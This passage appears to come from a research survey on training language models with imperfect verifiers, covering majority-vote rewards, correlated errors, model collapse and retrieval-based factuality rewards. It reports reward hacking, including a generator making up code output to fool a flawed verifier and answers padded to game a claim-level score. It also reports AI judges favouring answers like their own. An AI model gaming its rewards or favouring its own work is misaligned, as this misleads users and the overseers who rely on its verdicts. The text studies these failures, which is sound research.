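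$$R_\perp^2 = \frac{W s_e^2\,(1-\rho_e+W\rho_e)}{B s_g^2\,(1-\rho_g+B\rho_g)}.$$

When the errors have no common direction, $\rho_e$ is zero, and the ratio shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. When the errors are coherent, meaning they push the model the same way on many questions, the ratio never falls below about $\varepsilon\,(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$.

In an illustrative case without shrinkage, 40% of the majorities are wrong, errors and gold gradients are equally large, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02, which is close to the measured value. With incoherent errors and 256 questions, the cosine between the two updates is 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. With ten times as many questions, it is 0.996. If the errors are instead five times as aligned as the gold gradients, the cosine is 0.76 with 256 questions and still about 0.75 with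 an unlimited batch.

### What the gradients showed

To test this, Wilson and colleagues computed both updates from the same answers for five models, three from the Qwen family and two from the Llama family. Two gold updates from different questions don't match perfectly either. Their cosine ranged from 0.37 to 0.84, because most of each question's gradient is peculiar to that question. So the team split the questions into halves and calculated

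$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}},$$

where $X$ compares the vote on one half with gold on the other, $Y$ compares gold with gold and $Z$ compares vote with vote. This corrected cosine estimates how well the two updates would match with unlimited questions. On the five models it came to between 0.997 and 1.013, and 1 was inside every 95% interval. (A true cosine can't exceed 1, but a ratio of noisy estimates can.)

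They then deliberately corrupted gold labels, using answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One set of labels had random flips. The other had about the same number of flips, but they followed a rule that marked the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right.

| Labels flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, flips by the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
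| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

If each label flips at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected update is $1-2\varepsilon$ times the gold update, so flipping 20% of labels leaves it pointing in the right direction but only 60% as long. The shared rule favours short answers on every question, and at 30% its update pointed slightly away from the gold update. Wilson and colleagues give no interval for the 1.04 in the last row because it is too noisy.

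This is strong evidence that the error rate alone is a poor guide to the damage, but how aligned the errors are doesn't predict it alone either. An off-the-shelf reward model had errors at least as aligned as those of the shared rule, yet its corrected cosine was 0.98. The size of the errors also matters, and an error that lies along the gold direction only rescales the step.

### One question or a whole batch?

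The earlier account by He and colleagues covers training on one question at a time, where majority voting can only make the model more confident in the answer it already prefers. The whole update comes from that question's gradient, so if the label is wrong, no gradients from other questions can counteract it.

In a large batch, the effect of the other questions can outweigh that of a question with a wrong majority. To a first approximation, the majority-vote update still made right answers more likely on 82% of the 76 questions with a wrong majority in Wilson and colleagues' first batch. The improvement also seemed to transfer to new problems. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, had a wrong majority on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in a held-out maths test. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, 13 of those 66 had a right majority, compared with about five expected from resampling alone.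 The majority went from right to wrong on three of the other 68.

Training on gold labels still did better, raising the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on all 500 test problems from 0.747 to 0.845, compared with 0.772 for majority-vote training. Single-sample accuracy rose by similar amounts, 26 points with gold labels and 24 with majority votes. Majority-vote training therefore improved single samples much more than the vote, as sharpening would. The one-question account seems to explain most of what majority-vote training achieved in this run, and transfer between questions seems to explain the rest.

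The two updates point the same way in expectation, so it is less clear why gold labels won. If leftover noise were the cause, larger batches should help, but doubling the batch from 256 to 512 questions didn't close the gap. The errors may build up over time. Over nine training steps, the errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.03 with one another, compared with 0.001 for a random reward, and their sum grew slightly faster than a random walk.

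Another possible cause is the questions whose samples are all right or all wrong. The main comparison left these questions out because gold labels give no signal on them, but a majority vote often still rewards some answers. Including them raised the misdirection in the first batch from 0.43 to 0.75 of the gold update, although the corrected cosine stayed close to 1.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge limits to this finding. They trained only one model, from a family known to improve even on rewards unrelated to correctness. They also measured raw gradients, which the optimiser rescales during training. Most importantly, a match at each step doesn't guarantee that two training runs end in the same place.

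Their runs lasted 26 steps, whereas Shafayat and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues saw collapse after several hundred. By then the models were giving the same final answer to almost every question, so their errors were almost completely coherent. The batch account can therefore explain both the early success and the later collapse, but nobody has yet measured how the errors change between the two.

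### Different models, similar mistakes

A developer might poll several models instead of sampling one, to get more independent answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how independent different models' errors are, using the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with up to ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

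Models from the same company shared more errors with each other, but so did accurate models, even across companies. Flawed tests may explain some of this overlap. If an answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will be counted as sharing a mistake, and this will happen most often to the best models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible reasons why GPT and Claude models in its small sample gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence.

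Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned the overlap into a number of votes. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. If $k$ judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation of $\bar\phi$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

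independent ones. The measured correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2. However many judges of this kind a developer adds, the number can't exceed $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, the best single judge 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual records would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli's gold labels were the majority votes of 100 human readers, and the readers disagreed a lot on a third of the items, so some of the "errors" are reasonable minority readings. Questions of law leave less room for reasonable disagreement, but the results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

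On the same benchmark, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Guessing could explain this, since 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 99% of the time. Open-ended questions are a fairer test. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, found some open-ended maths, code and science questions that none of the models answered correctly, so no method of choosing among their answers could get those right. The share of such questions was 2.5 to 8.3 times larger than the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. It fell almost to zero when the same science questions were multiple-choice.

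Would two models from different companies do, if one only had to catch the other's mistakes? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims. If two judges accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept a false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

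When the team used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, and the models' individual error rates mattered more than their families.

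Gorbett and colleagues can expose some of these shared errors without labels by pairing a claim such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" with its opposite, "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each accept both statements, both must have accepted a false one. But if both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, like the witnesses' false story, and the method can't detect the error.

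### Judges that favour their own answers

The overlap is a bigger problem when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues simulated a judge that marks an answer correct when it matches the judge's own. This judge accepts wrong answers that it shares with the model it is grading, so it overrates weaker models, especially those from its own company. It also underrates stronger models, because it rejects their right answers to questions it gets wrong itself.

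Real AI judges show a similar bias when they decide whether an answer is correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen judge passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model, though the small model scored 41% and the large one 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

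It's harder to show that a judge prefers its own writing as such, since a strong model may choose its own answer because it is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing each judge's scores with gold judgements. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models, and treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most a quarter of a point out of ten. Each model then chose twice between its own answer and an equally good one, with the order swapped the second time.

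Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed little preference. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43% for pairs written by other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%. The smallest Llama was one of the three neutral models, but its result means little because it almost never made the same choice after the order changed. Two other language models judged which answers were "equally good", so the measure's correction for one model's taste depends on theirs.

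So self-preference is not universal, at least in matters of style and general quality, but it can persist even when the other work is better. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how six recent models did on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. The tasks were open-ended, such as the graphic design and research planning that Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe in *We tried to automate Epoch*. None of the models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, and they preferred their own output to better human work. A model trained on its own verdicts about such tasks would learn to prefer the worse version.

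### Where outside evidence is worth most

"Shared" has meant both shared across models and shared across questions, but an error can be one without the other. If all models misremember the same date, a second model can't correct the first on that question, but the error has little effect on a large batch of other questions. If one model prefers short answers on every question and other models don't, a second model could catch the preference, but without one it will bias the whole update. The worst case is a misconception that many models hold and that affects many questions, because neither a second model nor a larger batch removes it.

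Outside evidence is most valuable in the same places. Suppose a generator and a discriminator each accept 20% of false claims. The formula from Gorbett and colleagues gives the share that both accept. An outside check that catches 75% of false claims, regardless of whether the two models accept them, would cut that share to a quarter of its original size.

| Correlation between the two models' errors | False claims both accept | Caught by the outside check |
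|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.36 | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 15.0% |

The same check catches five times as many false claims when the two models share all their errors as when they share them only by chance. Gold labels should follow a similar pattern in training. When errors are specific to single questions, a large batch already cancels most of them. Wilson and colleagues expect gold labels to help most when errors recur across questions, such as on subjects with widespread misconceptions. Their results with flipped labels support this, but they haven't compared training runs on such subjects.

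Goel and colleagues fine-tuned the stronger model in each of 12 pairs on the weaker model's labels. The stronger models gained more on tasks where the two differed more and so shared fewer blind spots.

A developer with a limited budget for outside checks needs to spend some of it on answers that the two models agree on. Checking disputed answers will find errors, because when the models disagree, at least one of them is wrong. But checking only those answers would miss every error in the middle column of the table, where the models agree.

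## How good must a verifier be, and where does training on its verdicts lead?

Outside checks can be wrong too. Test suites leave out cases, human reviewers miss mistakes, and whether a classifier labels a photograph as real depends on the photographs in its training set. How much these errors matter depends on how good the generator already is and how often training repeats. Much of the theory on this comes from research on model collapse, the loss of quality or variety when developers repeatedly train models on model-generated data.

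### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the unfiltered output of the one before. The outputs drifted from the original data and lost variety.

Chance alone can cause this. Suppose a word occurs once in a large corpus, and a model that has learned every word's frequency exactly writes a new corpus of the same length. The word has about a 37% chance of not appearing in the new corpus, and if it doesn't appear, no later model in the chain can learn it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the time a chain of models takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to the word's count in the original corpus. It also shows that when a bell curve is refitted each round to $n$ samples from the previous curve, its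 spread shrinks to almost nothing in roughly $n$ rounds.

Larger language models decline too, though slowly. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds in which OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each generated a billion tokens and then continued pre-training on that text. When the models generated the text from empty prompts, the smaller model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 58.6, and the larger model's from 65.3 to 63.6. Prompting the models with short passages of real text didn't prevent the decline.

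Filtering by the model's own confidence didn't help much either. In a one-round test, the smaller model wrote three times as much text, and the team kept a third of it based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Training on the best third left the average unchanged at 59.9, while training on a billion tokens of real text from the next training stage's corpus raised it to 60.6. The larger model's average stayed at 65.3 after training on that corpus but fell to 64.5 after training on its own text.

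Nakamura and colleagues conclude that reported cases of self-improvement probably succeeded because human-designed pipelines brought in outside intelligence. Their experiment, which had no such pipeline, shows that capable models can get worse when they train on more of their own text, but it doesn't test that explanation directly.

### Keeping the real data

One remedy is to keep the original data in the training set. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. Test loss rose each round when they replaced the previous training set with the latest model's output, but stayed level or fell when they added that output to all the earlier data. Replacing the data with ever larger synthetic sets only slowed the rise, so volume alone doesn't explain the difference.

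A simple calculation shows why the original data help. Suppose a model estimates a quantity from a batch of data, and the batch's sampling error has variance $s^2$. If each new batch replaces the old one, every round adds another $s^2$, and the total grows without limit. If the batches accumulate, the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data. It moves the estimate $1/i$ as far and adds $s^2/i^2$, so the total is

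$$s^2\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \cdots\right) < 1.65\,s^2.$$

If each synthetic set replaces the one before it and is larger, the terms are $1, \tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{3}$ and so on, and their sum still grows without limit, though slowly.

In this calculation the error never falls below its starting value, because the original sample contains no facts that the first model lacked. Accumulating data also gave weaker protection for images. In a test on pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the output. Fresh real data can help more, because each batch adds new information.

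### One round of filtering

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse another remedy, in which a verifier discards bad synthetic examples before each round of training. In their model, an output $y$ depends on inputs $x$ through unknown true parameters $\theta^\star$, plus random noise $\xi$:

$$y = x^\top\theta^\star + \xi.$$

The generator first estimates $\theta^\star$ from real data. It then produces synthetic examples from its estimate, and makes a new estimate from the ones the verifier accepts. The verifier's knowledge is a ball of radius $r$ around a centre $\theta_c$, and the theory assumes that the true parameters lie somewhere inside it. The verifier accepts an example if

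$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\|x\| + \sigma_c,$$

where $\sigma_c$ is an allowance for noise. The generator receives only yes or no and never learns $\theta_c$ or $r$. The distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$ is the verifier's bias.

Take the simplest case, a single unknown number whose true value is 0, with noise of standard deviation 1. Let the verifier's centre be 0.3, and let it accept values within about 1.8 of that centre. A generator whose estimate is too high produces values around that estimate. The verifier rejects more of the high values than the low ones, so the average of the accepted values is closer to 0.3. To a good approximation, with plenty of synthetic data, each round gives

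$$x_{k+1} = 0.3 + 0.7\,(x_k - 0.3).$$

The contraction factor, 0.7, is the share of the distance to the centre that remains after a round. Near the centre, it equals the share of the samples' variance that remains after the verifier cuts off the extremes.

Yi and colleagues split the expected squared error after one round into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{synthetic variance} + \text{verification variance} + \text{verification bias}.$$

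Synthetic variance comes from having finitely many synthetic examples, and more examples reduce it. Verification variance is what remains of the chance error in the original real data. Verification bias is the square of the average shift that the verifier causes.

If the generator starts from 25 real measurements, its expected squared error is $1/25 = 0.040$. After a round with unlimited synthetic data, the synthetic variance is zero, the verification variance is $0.7^2 \times 0.040 = 0.020$, and the verification bias is $(0.3 \times 0.3)^2 = 0.008$, so the error falls to 0.028. A generator that starts from 100 measurements has an error of 0.010, and the same round raises it to 0.013.

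### Repeated filtering

Over many rounds, the estimate converges to whatever the verifier believes. Yi and colleagues prove that, for some contraction factor $\rho$ below 1,

$$D_{k+1} \le \rho^2 D_k + \frac{\rho\, d\,\sigma^2}{n_k},$$

where $D_k$ is the expected squared distance between the estimate and the verifier's centre after $k$ rounds, $d$ the number of parameters, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise and $n_k$ the number of accepted examples per parameter in the round that follows. Each round multiplies the squared distance by at most $\rho^2$ and adds some noise. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing without limit, the noise dies away and the distance shrinks to zero. The true parameters $\theta^\star$ appear nowhere in the bound.

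The one-number example shows what this means for different starting points. Since the truth is 0, each entry is also the generator's error.

| Round | Starts at 1.0 | Starts at 0.1 | Starts at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.16 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.20 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The generator that starts with an error of 1.0 loses two thirds of it, while the one that starts with 0.1 ends up with almost three times its initial error. So the same verifier helps a weak model and harms a strong one. In the long run, training on the verifier's verdicts reduces a generator's error only if that error was initially larger than the verifier's bias.

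The generator that starts at −0.5 passes close to the truth in the third round and then moves away from it. Generators that start from 25 real measurements follow a similar pattern on average. Their expected squared error falls from 0.040 to 0.028 after one round, then rises to 0.033 after two and 0.044 after three, which is worse than with no filtering. It eventually reaches 0.090. A developer who tested the method for only one round would therefore reach the wrong conclusion about running it for ten.

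A stricter verifier (smaller $r$) changes how fast the estimate moves but not where it ends up. Even with a perfectly centred verifier, training takes several rounds, because each round removes only part of the initial error, no matter how many synthetic examples it uses.

A verifier that rejects values on one side only is much worse. If it rejects everything above some limit and nothing below, every round removes some high values and lowers the average. Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate eventually falls below any bound.

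The two remedies can also work together. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of each round's training data in the example is fresh real data with an average of 0, and the rest is filtered synthetic data. The estimate then settles where

$$x = (1-\alpha)(0.09 + 0.7x).$$

With 10% real data it settles at 0.22 instead of 0.30, and with 50% at 0.07. Real data reduce the effect of the verifier's bias, but they remove it completely only if they replace all the synthetic data.

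### Handwritten digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues tested these predictions on images of handwritten digits. The generator, a small image model, started from only 500 real images. Before each round, a discriminator scored the generator's new images, and the team kept the top 10% for each digit. They measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.

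With a discriminator trained on 60,000 real images, the distance fell quickly and then levelled off, reaching 21.17 after 40 rounds. The same kind of generator trained directly on all 60,000 images scored 17.56. Without filtering, the images degraded badly. Discriminators trained on fewer real images gave smaller gains, and with the weakest, quality levelled off early or declined.

The discriminator was trained on 120 times as many real images as the generator, so the experiment shows that yes-or-no verdicts can transfer much of the information in real data. Training the generator directly on all 60,000 images would still work better. When the generator started from all 60,000, filtering prevented collapse but brought no improvement. This fits the theory, since the discriminator then had no outside evidence to add.

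A different measure, a loss based on how well the model accounts for real test images, showed the predicted reversal. It fell for 10 to 15 rounds, then rose, ending near 111, compared with 92 for the model trained on all the real images. Adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 synthetic images per round changed how quickly the loss moved but hardly affected its final value. Yi and colleagues attribute the bias to the discriminator favoring realistic-looking digits, since it rejected kinds that were harder to generate.

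They also fine-tuned a language model with 135 million parameters to summarise news. In each of 15 rounds, they kept the one-eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off, whereas training without the filter left them near their starting level. The human summaries served as gold labels, so the experiment tests filtering with a reliable verifier and provides little evidence about a biased one.

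The linear theory assumes that one set of true parameters exists and that the model can represent it, which may not hold for language. It measures distance from the truth with a single number, so it can't distinguish a loss of accuracy from a loss of variety. It also keeps the verifier fixed, while a majority vote's verdicts change with the model. Finally, its generator only imitates accepted examples. In reinforcement learning, the generator also learns which features get an answer accepted.

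### How many wrong answers can a filter let through?

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how accurate selection must be in a setting where every answer is simply right or wrong. Let $\varepsilon$ be the generator's error rate, $\phi$ the chance that the verifier keeps a right answer and $\psi$ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Right answers outnumber wrong ones among those kept if $(1-\varepsilon)\phi > \varepsilon\psi$, which means

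$$\varepsilon < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

Feng and colleagues prove that a simple two-class classifier trained on unlimited data of this kind becomes perfectly accurate below this threshold and learns the exact opposite of the truth above it. The threshold is 50% with no filter, and a verifier that keeps 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones raises it to 75%.

The switch is sharp because the classifier always gives the more common label. Suppose the verifier keeps 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, and the generator is wrong 70% of the time. The classifier fails because the generator's error rate is above the 55% threshold. A model that samples its answers in proportion to its training data would go from 30% right to 34% in the first round, and it would pass 50% in the fifth if the verifier's error rates stayed the same.

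To test their threshold on a harder task, Feng and colleagues trained a model to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices. Its top answer was within 1% of the truth 20% of the time. At least one of its 50 leading candidates was that accurate 60% of the time, but selecting by the model's own ranking produced an accurate one only 19% of the time. A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the original model, while perfect filtering nearly doubled the accuracy.

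They then had a verifier keep every right answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. Training on the kept answers began to beat the generator at a threshold of about 0.65, which means keeping roughly 54% of the wrong answers. The formula would put the threshold at about 0.8, the generator's error rate. The filter may have needed less accuracy than predicted because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, so the right answer can be the most common without being a majority.

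A better model isn't always a better verifier. In a news-summary experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on an eighth of a dataset and had it summarise all the articles. A fine-tuned Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but selecting the Llama-2 summaries to which it assigned the highest probability worked about as well as selecting at random. Selection by Llama-2 itself worked better, and training on the summaries it selected produced a model that beat the original generator.

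This seems to conflict with the OLMo-2 result, where a model's own confidence added nothing. But Llama-2 received many articles from outside its fine-tuning set, and Feng and colleagues credit the gain partly to that new information. They also suggest that self-selection favours examples that are easy to learn. Selection by overlap with the human summaries still worked best, and training on the top eighth of the synthetic summaries beat training on the full set of human ones.

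### Errors that a generator can learn to exploit

In reinforcement learning with random verifier errors, the threshold depends on Youden's index $J$, the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Rad and colleagues model the generator's share of wrong answers $p$ as changing at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

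where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of $J$ decides whether the model improves, and its size affects only the speed. If the generator never produces a right answer, $p$ is 1 and nothing changes, however good the verifier is.

A 3-billion-parameter model trained to write Python became more accurate when $J$ was positive and less accurate when it was negative. Every positive value would eventually lead to the same result, but real training runs end before then. *Checking the Checkers* reports a score of 20.8 with a clean verifier. At $J = 0.3$, the score was 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances.

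Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training on another coding task tolerated considerable random error. Each time a question came up, they reversed the test results for all its answers together with a set probability. At rates up to 20%, the trained model scored within one point of a model trained without reversals, and at 30% it scored about two points lower, though the confidence intervals allow larger losses. At 40%, performance dropped substantially. As with randomly flipped gold labels, these reversals shrink the average update without changing its direction.

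They then replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the generator peaked at 0.871, close to the clean run's 0.900, but with a 4-billion-parameter judge it reached only 0.704. Under the smaller judge, rewards kept rising after the true score had begun to fall. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, so rarely rejecting correct code was not enough to make a judge good for training.

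Errors like these can persist in a way that random flips don't. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect with a verifier for long sums that was exact except for one deliberate flaw, which was that it accepted any answer containing a chosen word. A clean verifier led to 85.6% accuracy, according to *Checking the Checkers*. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, and when it was "python", accuracy collapsed to 0.6%.

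The generator learned to write code and make up its output, rather than just insert "python" into its usual answers. Egashira and colleagues therefore used the exact verifier to measure whether answers with a given phrase were better or worse than the model's other answers. Common phrases led to collapse when they accompanied worse answers and to a plateau when they accompanied better ones. Rare phrases that accompanied worse answers usually disappeared before they could do harm.

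One-sided errors were especially damaging here too. Training leveled off when the verifier accepted approximate sums. The results were worse when it accepted approximations only above the true value, or only below it, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. Wrongful rejections mostly delayed improvement. Even when the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

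Measuring a verifier only once, before training, can therefore be misleading, because it may no longer be good enough once the generator has improved. *Checking the Checkers* describes a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. For $J$ to stay positive, it had to accept more than 32% of right answers in the first case and more than 83% in the second.

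Occasional access to an exact verifier can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues found that when they used one in every tenth training step, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse took an exact verifier in every second step. In most cases the generator kept using the phrase that fooled the flawed verifier, but it also learned to give correct answers.

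## Can retrieved documents supply the missing evidence?

Egashira and colleagues could use an exact verifier because their questions were arithmetic problems. No program can check a biography that way, but a developer can search for documents on the subject and have a language model compare the biography with them. These documents count as outside evidence as long as neither the generator nor the discriminator wrote them, although a model still has to read them correctly.

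### From prompt to reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, built such a reward, called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR. They took prompts from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots, and used GPT-4.1 to select those whose answers contained checkable facts. Searching the web during training would be slow, so they collected the evidence in advance. For each prompt, they ran a Google search using the dataset's existing answer as the query and saved up to ten web pages. They dropped any prompt with fewer than three pages.

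During training, the generator writes eight answers to each prompt. For each answer, the standard search algorithm BM25 picks eight passages from the saved pages. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then reads the prompt, the whole answer and the passages, and looks for contradictions. The answer gets a reward of 0 if the model finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't.

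Under the verifier's instructions, neither an omission nor a claim that the passages don't address counts as an error, so an answer of "I don't know" earns the full reward.

This leniency and the penalty for moving away from the starting model together explain why a model might learn to abstain selectively. If the penalty stays tied to the original policy, full optimisation multiplies the odds of a rewarded answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ only once, as with majority votes. When $\beta$ is small, answers with a reward of 0 almost vanish, and answers with a reward of 1 keep their original proportions relative to each other. If a model starts out answering a question correctly 60% of the time, wrongly 39% of the time and with "I don't know" 1% of the time, and the verifier catches every wrong answer, the optimum is 98% correct and 2% "I don't know". On a harder question, where the model starts at 1%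 correct, 90% wrong and 9% "I don't know", the optimum is to abstain 90% of the time. Training can amplify abstention only if the starting model already abstains occasionally.

### Scoring claim by claim

The main alternative comes from VeriScore, which researchers first used to evaluate long answers. A language model splits the answer into small claims, a search engine finds evidence for each one, and a model checks whether the evidence supports it. The score is the share of supported claims.

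Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, turned VeriScore into a training reward. The original software took about two minutes per answer, which they cut to less than five seconds by running the steps in parallel and spreading the work over 32 graphics processors. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that each VeriScore calculation still takes about 33 searches and 336,000 input tokens, compared with no searches and about 1,500 tokens for a reward based on checklists and reward models prepared in advance. Binary RAR needs no searches during training and processes each answer only once, which made it two to four times as fast as VeriScore in Chen, Asai and colleagues' tests.

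We can compare the two rewards on a short answer about the Eiffel Tower. The answer claims that the tower is in Paris, that Gustave Eiffel's company built it, that it opened in 1899, and that its first visitor was a baker from Lyon. The saved pages support the first two claims but give the opening year as 1889. They don't mention the baker, whom the model made up.

| Version of the answer | Share of claims supported | Binary RAR |
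|---|---|---|
| As written | 2 of 4 = 0.50 | 0 |
| With six true statements about Paris added | 8 of 10 = 0.80 | 0 |
| With the year corrected | 3 of 4 = 0.75 | 1 |
| With the year corrected and the baker removed | 3 of 3 = 1.00 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | No claims, so 0 | 1 |

Padding the answer with facts about Paris raises the claim-by-claim score more than correcting the year does. If $F$ of the answer's $T$ claims are supported, adding a claim that has probability $s$ of being supported changes the expected score from $F/T$ to $(F+s)/(T+1)$. The expected score rises whenever $s$ is greater than $F/T$, whether or not the added claim is relevant.

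Binary RAR doesn't reward padding or detail. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of contradicting a passage, an answer with 30 claims passes 21% of the time and one with 13 claims passes 51%. An extra claim can never raise the expected reward, so only the penalty for moving away from the original policy keeps the answers informative. Binary RAR also gives the same reward whether or not the baker is there.

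### What happened in training

Both predicted weaknesses appeared in experiments by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. In early experiments, a model asked who Leon Wildes was answered that he was an immigration attorney, then recited correct facts about immigration law. When the researchers rewarded only the share of supported claims, that share rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, averaged over six benchmarks, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a small bonus for answers that a judge preferred to the original model's raised that rate to 54.4%, while the share of supported claims fell only slightly, to 68.1%.

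In one comparison, training with Binary RAR led to very short, uninformative answers when the penalty coefficient was 0.001, but not when it was 0.003. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried replacing the 0-or-1 verdict with a rating from 0 to 10 by the same verifier, and the generator learned to write in styles that the verifier rated too highly.

The main experiment compared the rewards on two sizes of Qwen3. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

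| | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims in long answers (average of two benchmarks) | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong short answers, with abstaining allowed (average of two benchmarks) | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| Score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten general benchmarks | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The paper's introduction gives a larger fall, from 76.2% to 45.8%, but that is for biographies alone. On biographies, the average number of claims dropped from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct ones hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model mostly dropped false claims.

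Short answers improved mainly because the model abstained more often. On PopQA, a set of questions about more and less famous subjects, the original model was wrong 71.2% of the time and right about 20%. After training with Binary RAR, it was wrong on 26.8% of the questions, right on about 18%, and abstained on the other 55%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. The model learned when to abstain but learned almost no new facts, which makes sense because the generator never received the documents.

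The comparison with VeriScore may not be entirely fair. The team stopped the VeriScore runs after 1,000 steps because the model's general abilities were getting worse, and ran the others for about 2,000. But they describe their VeriScore reward as the share of supported claims, without the relevance bonus that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found necessary. With that bonus, helpfulness might have dropped less.

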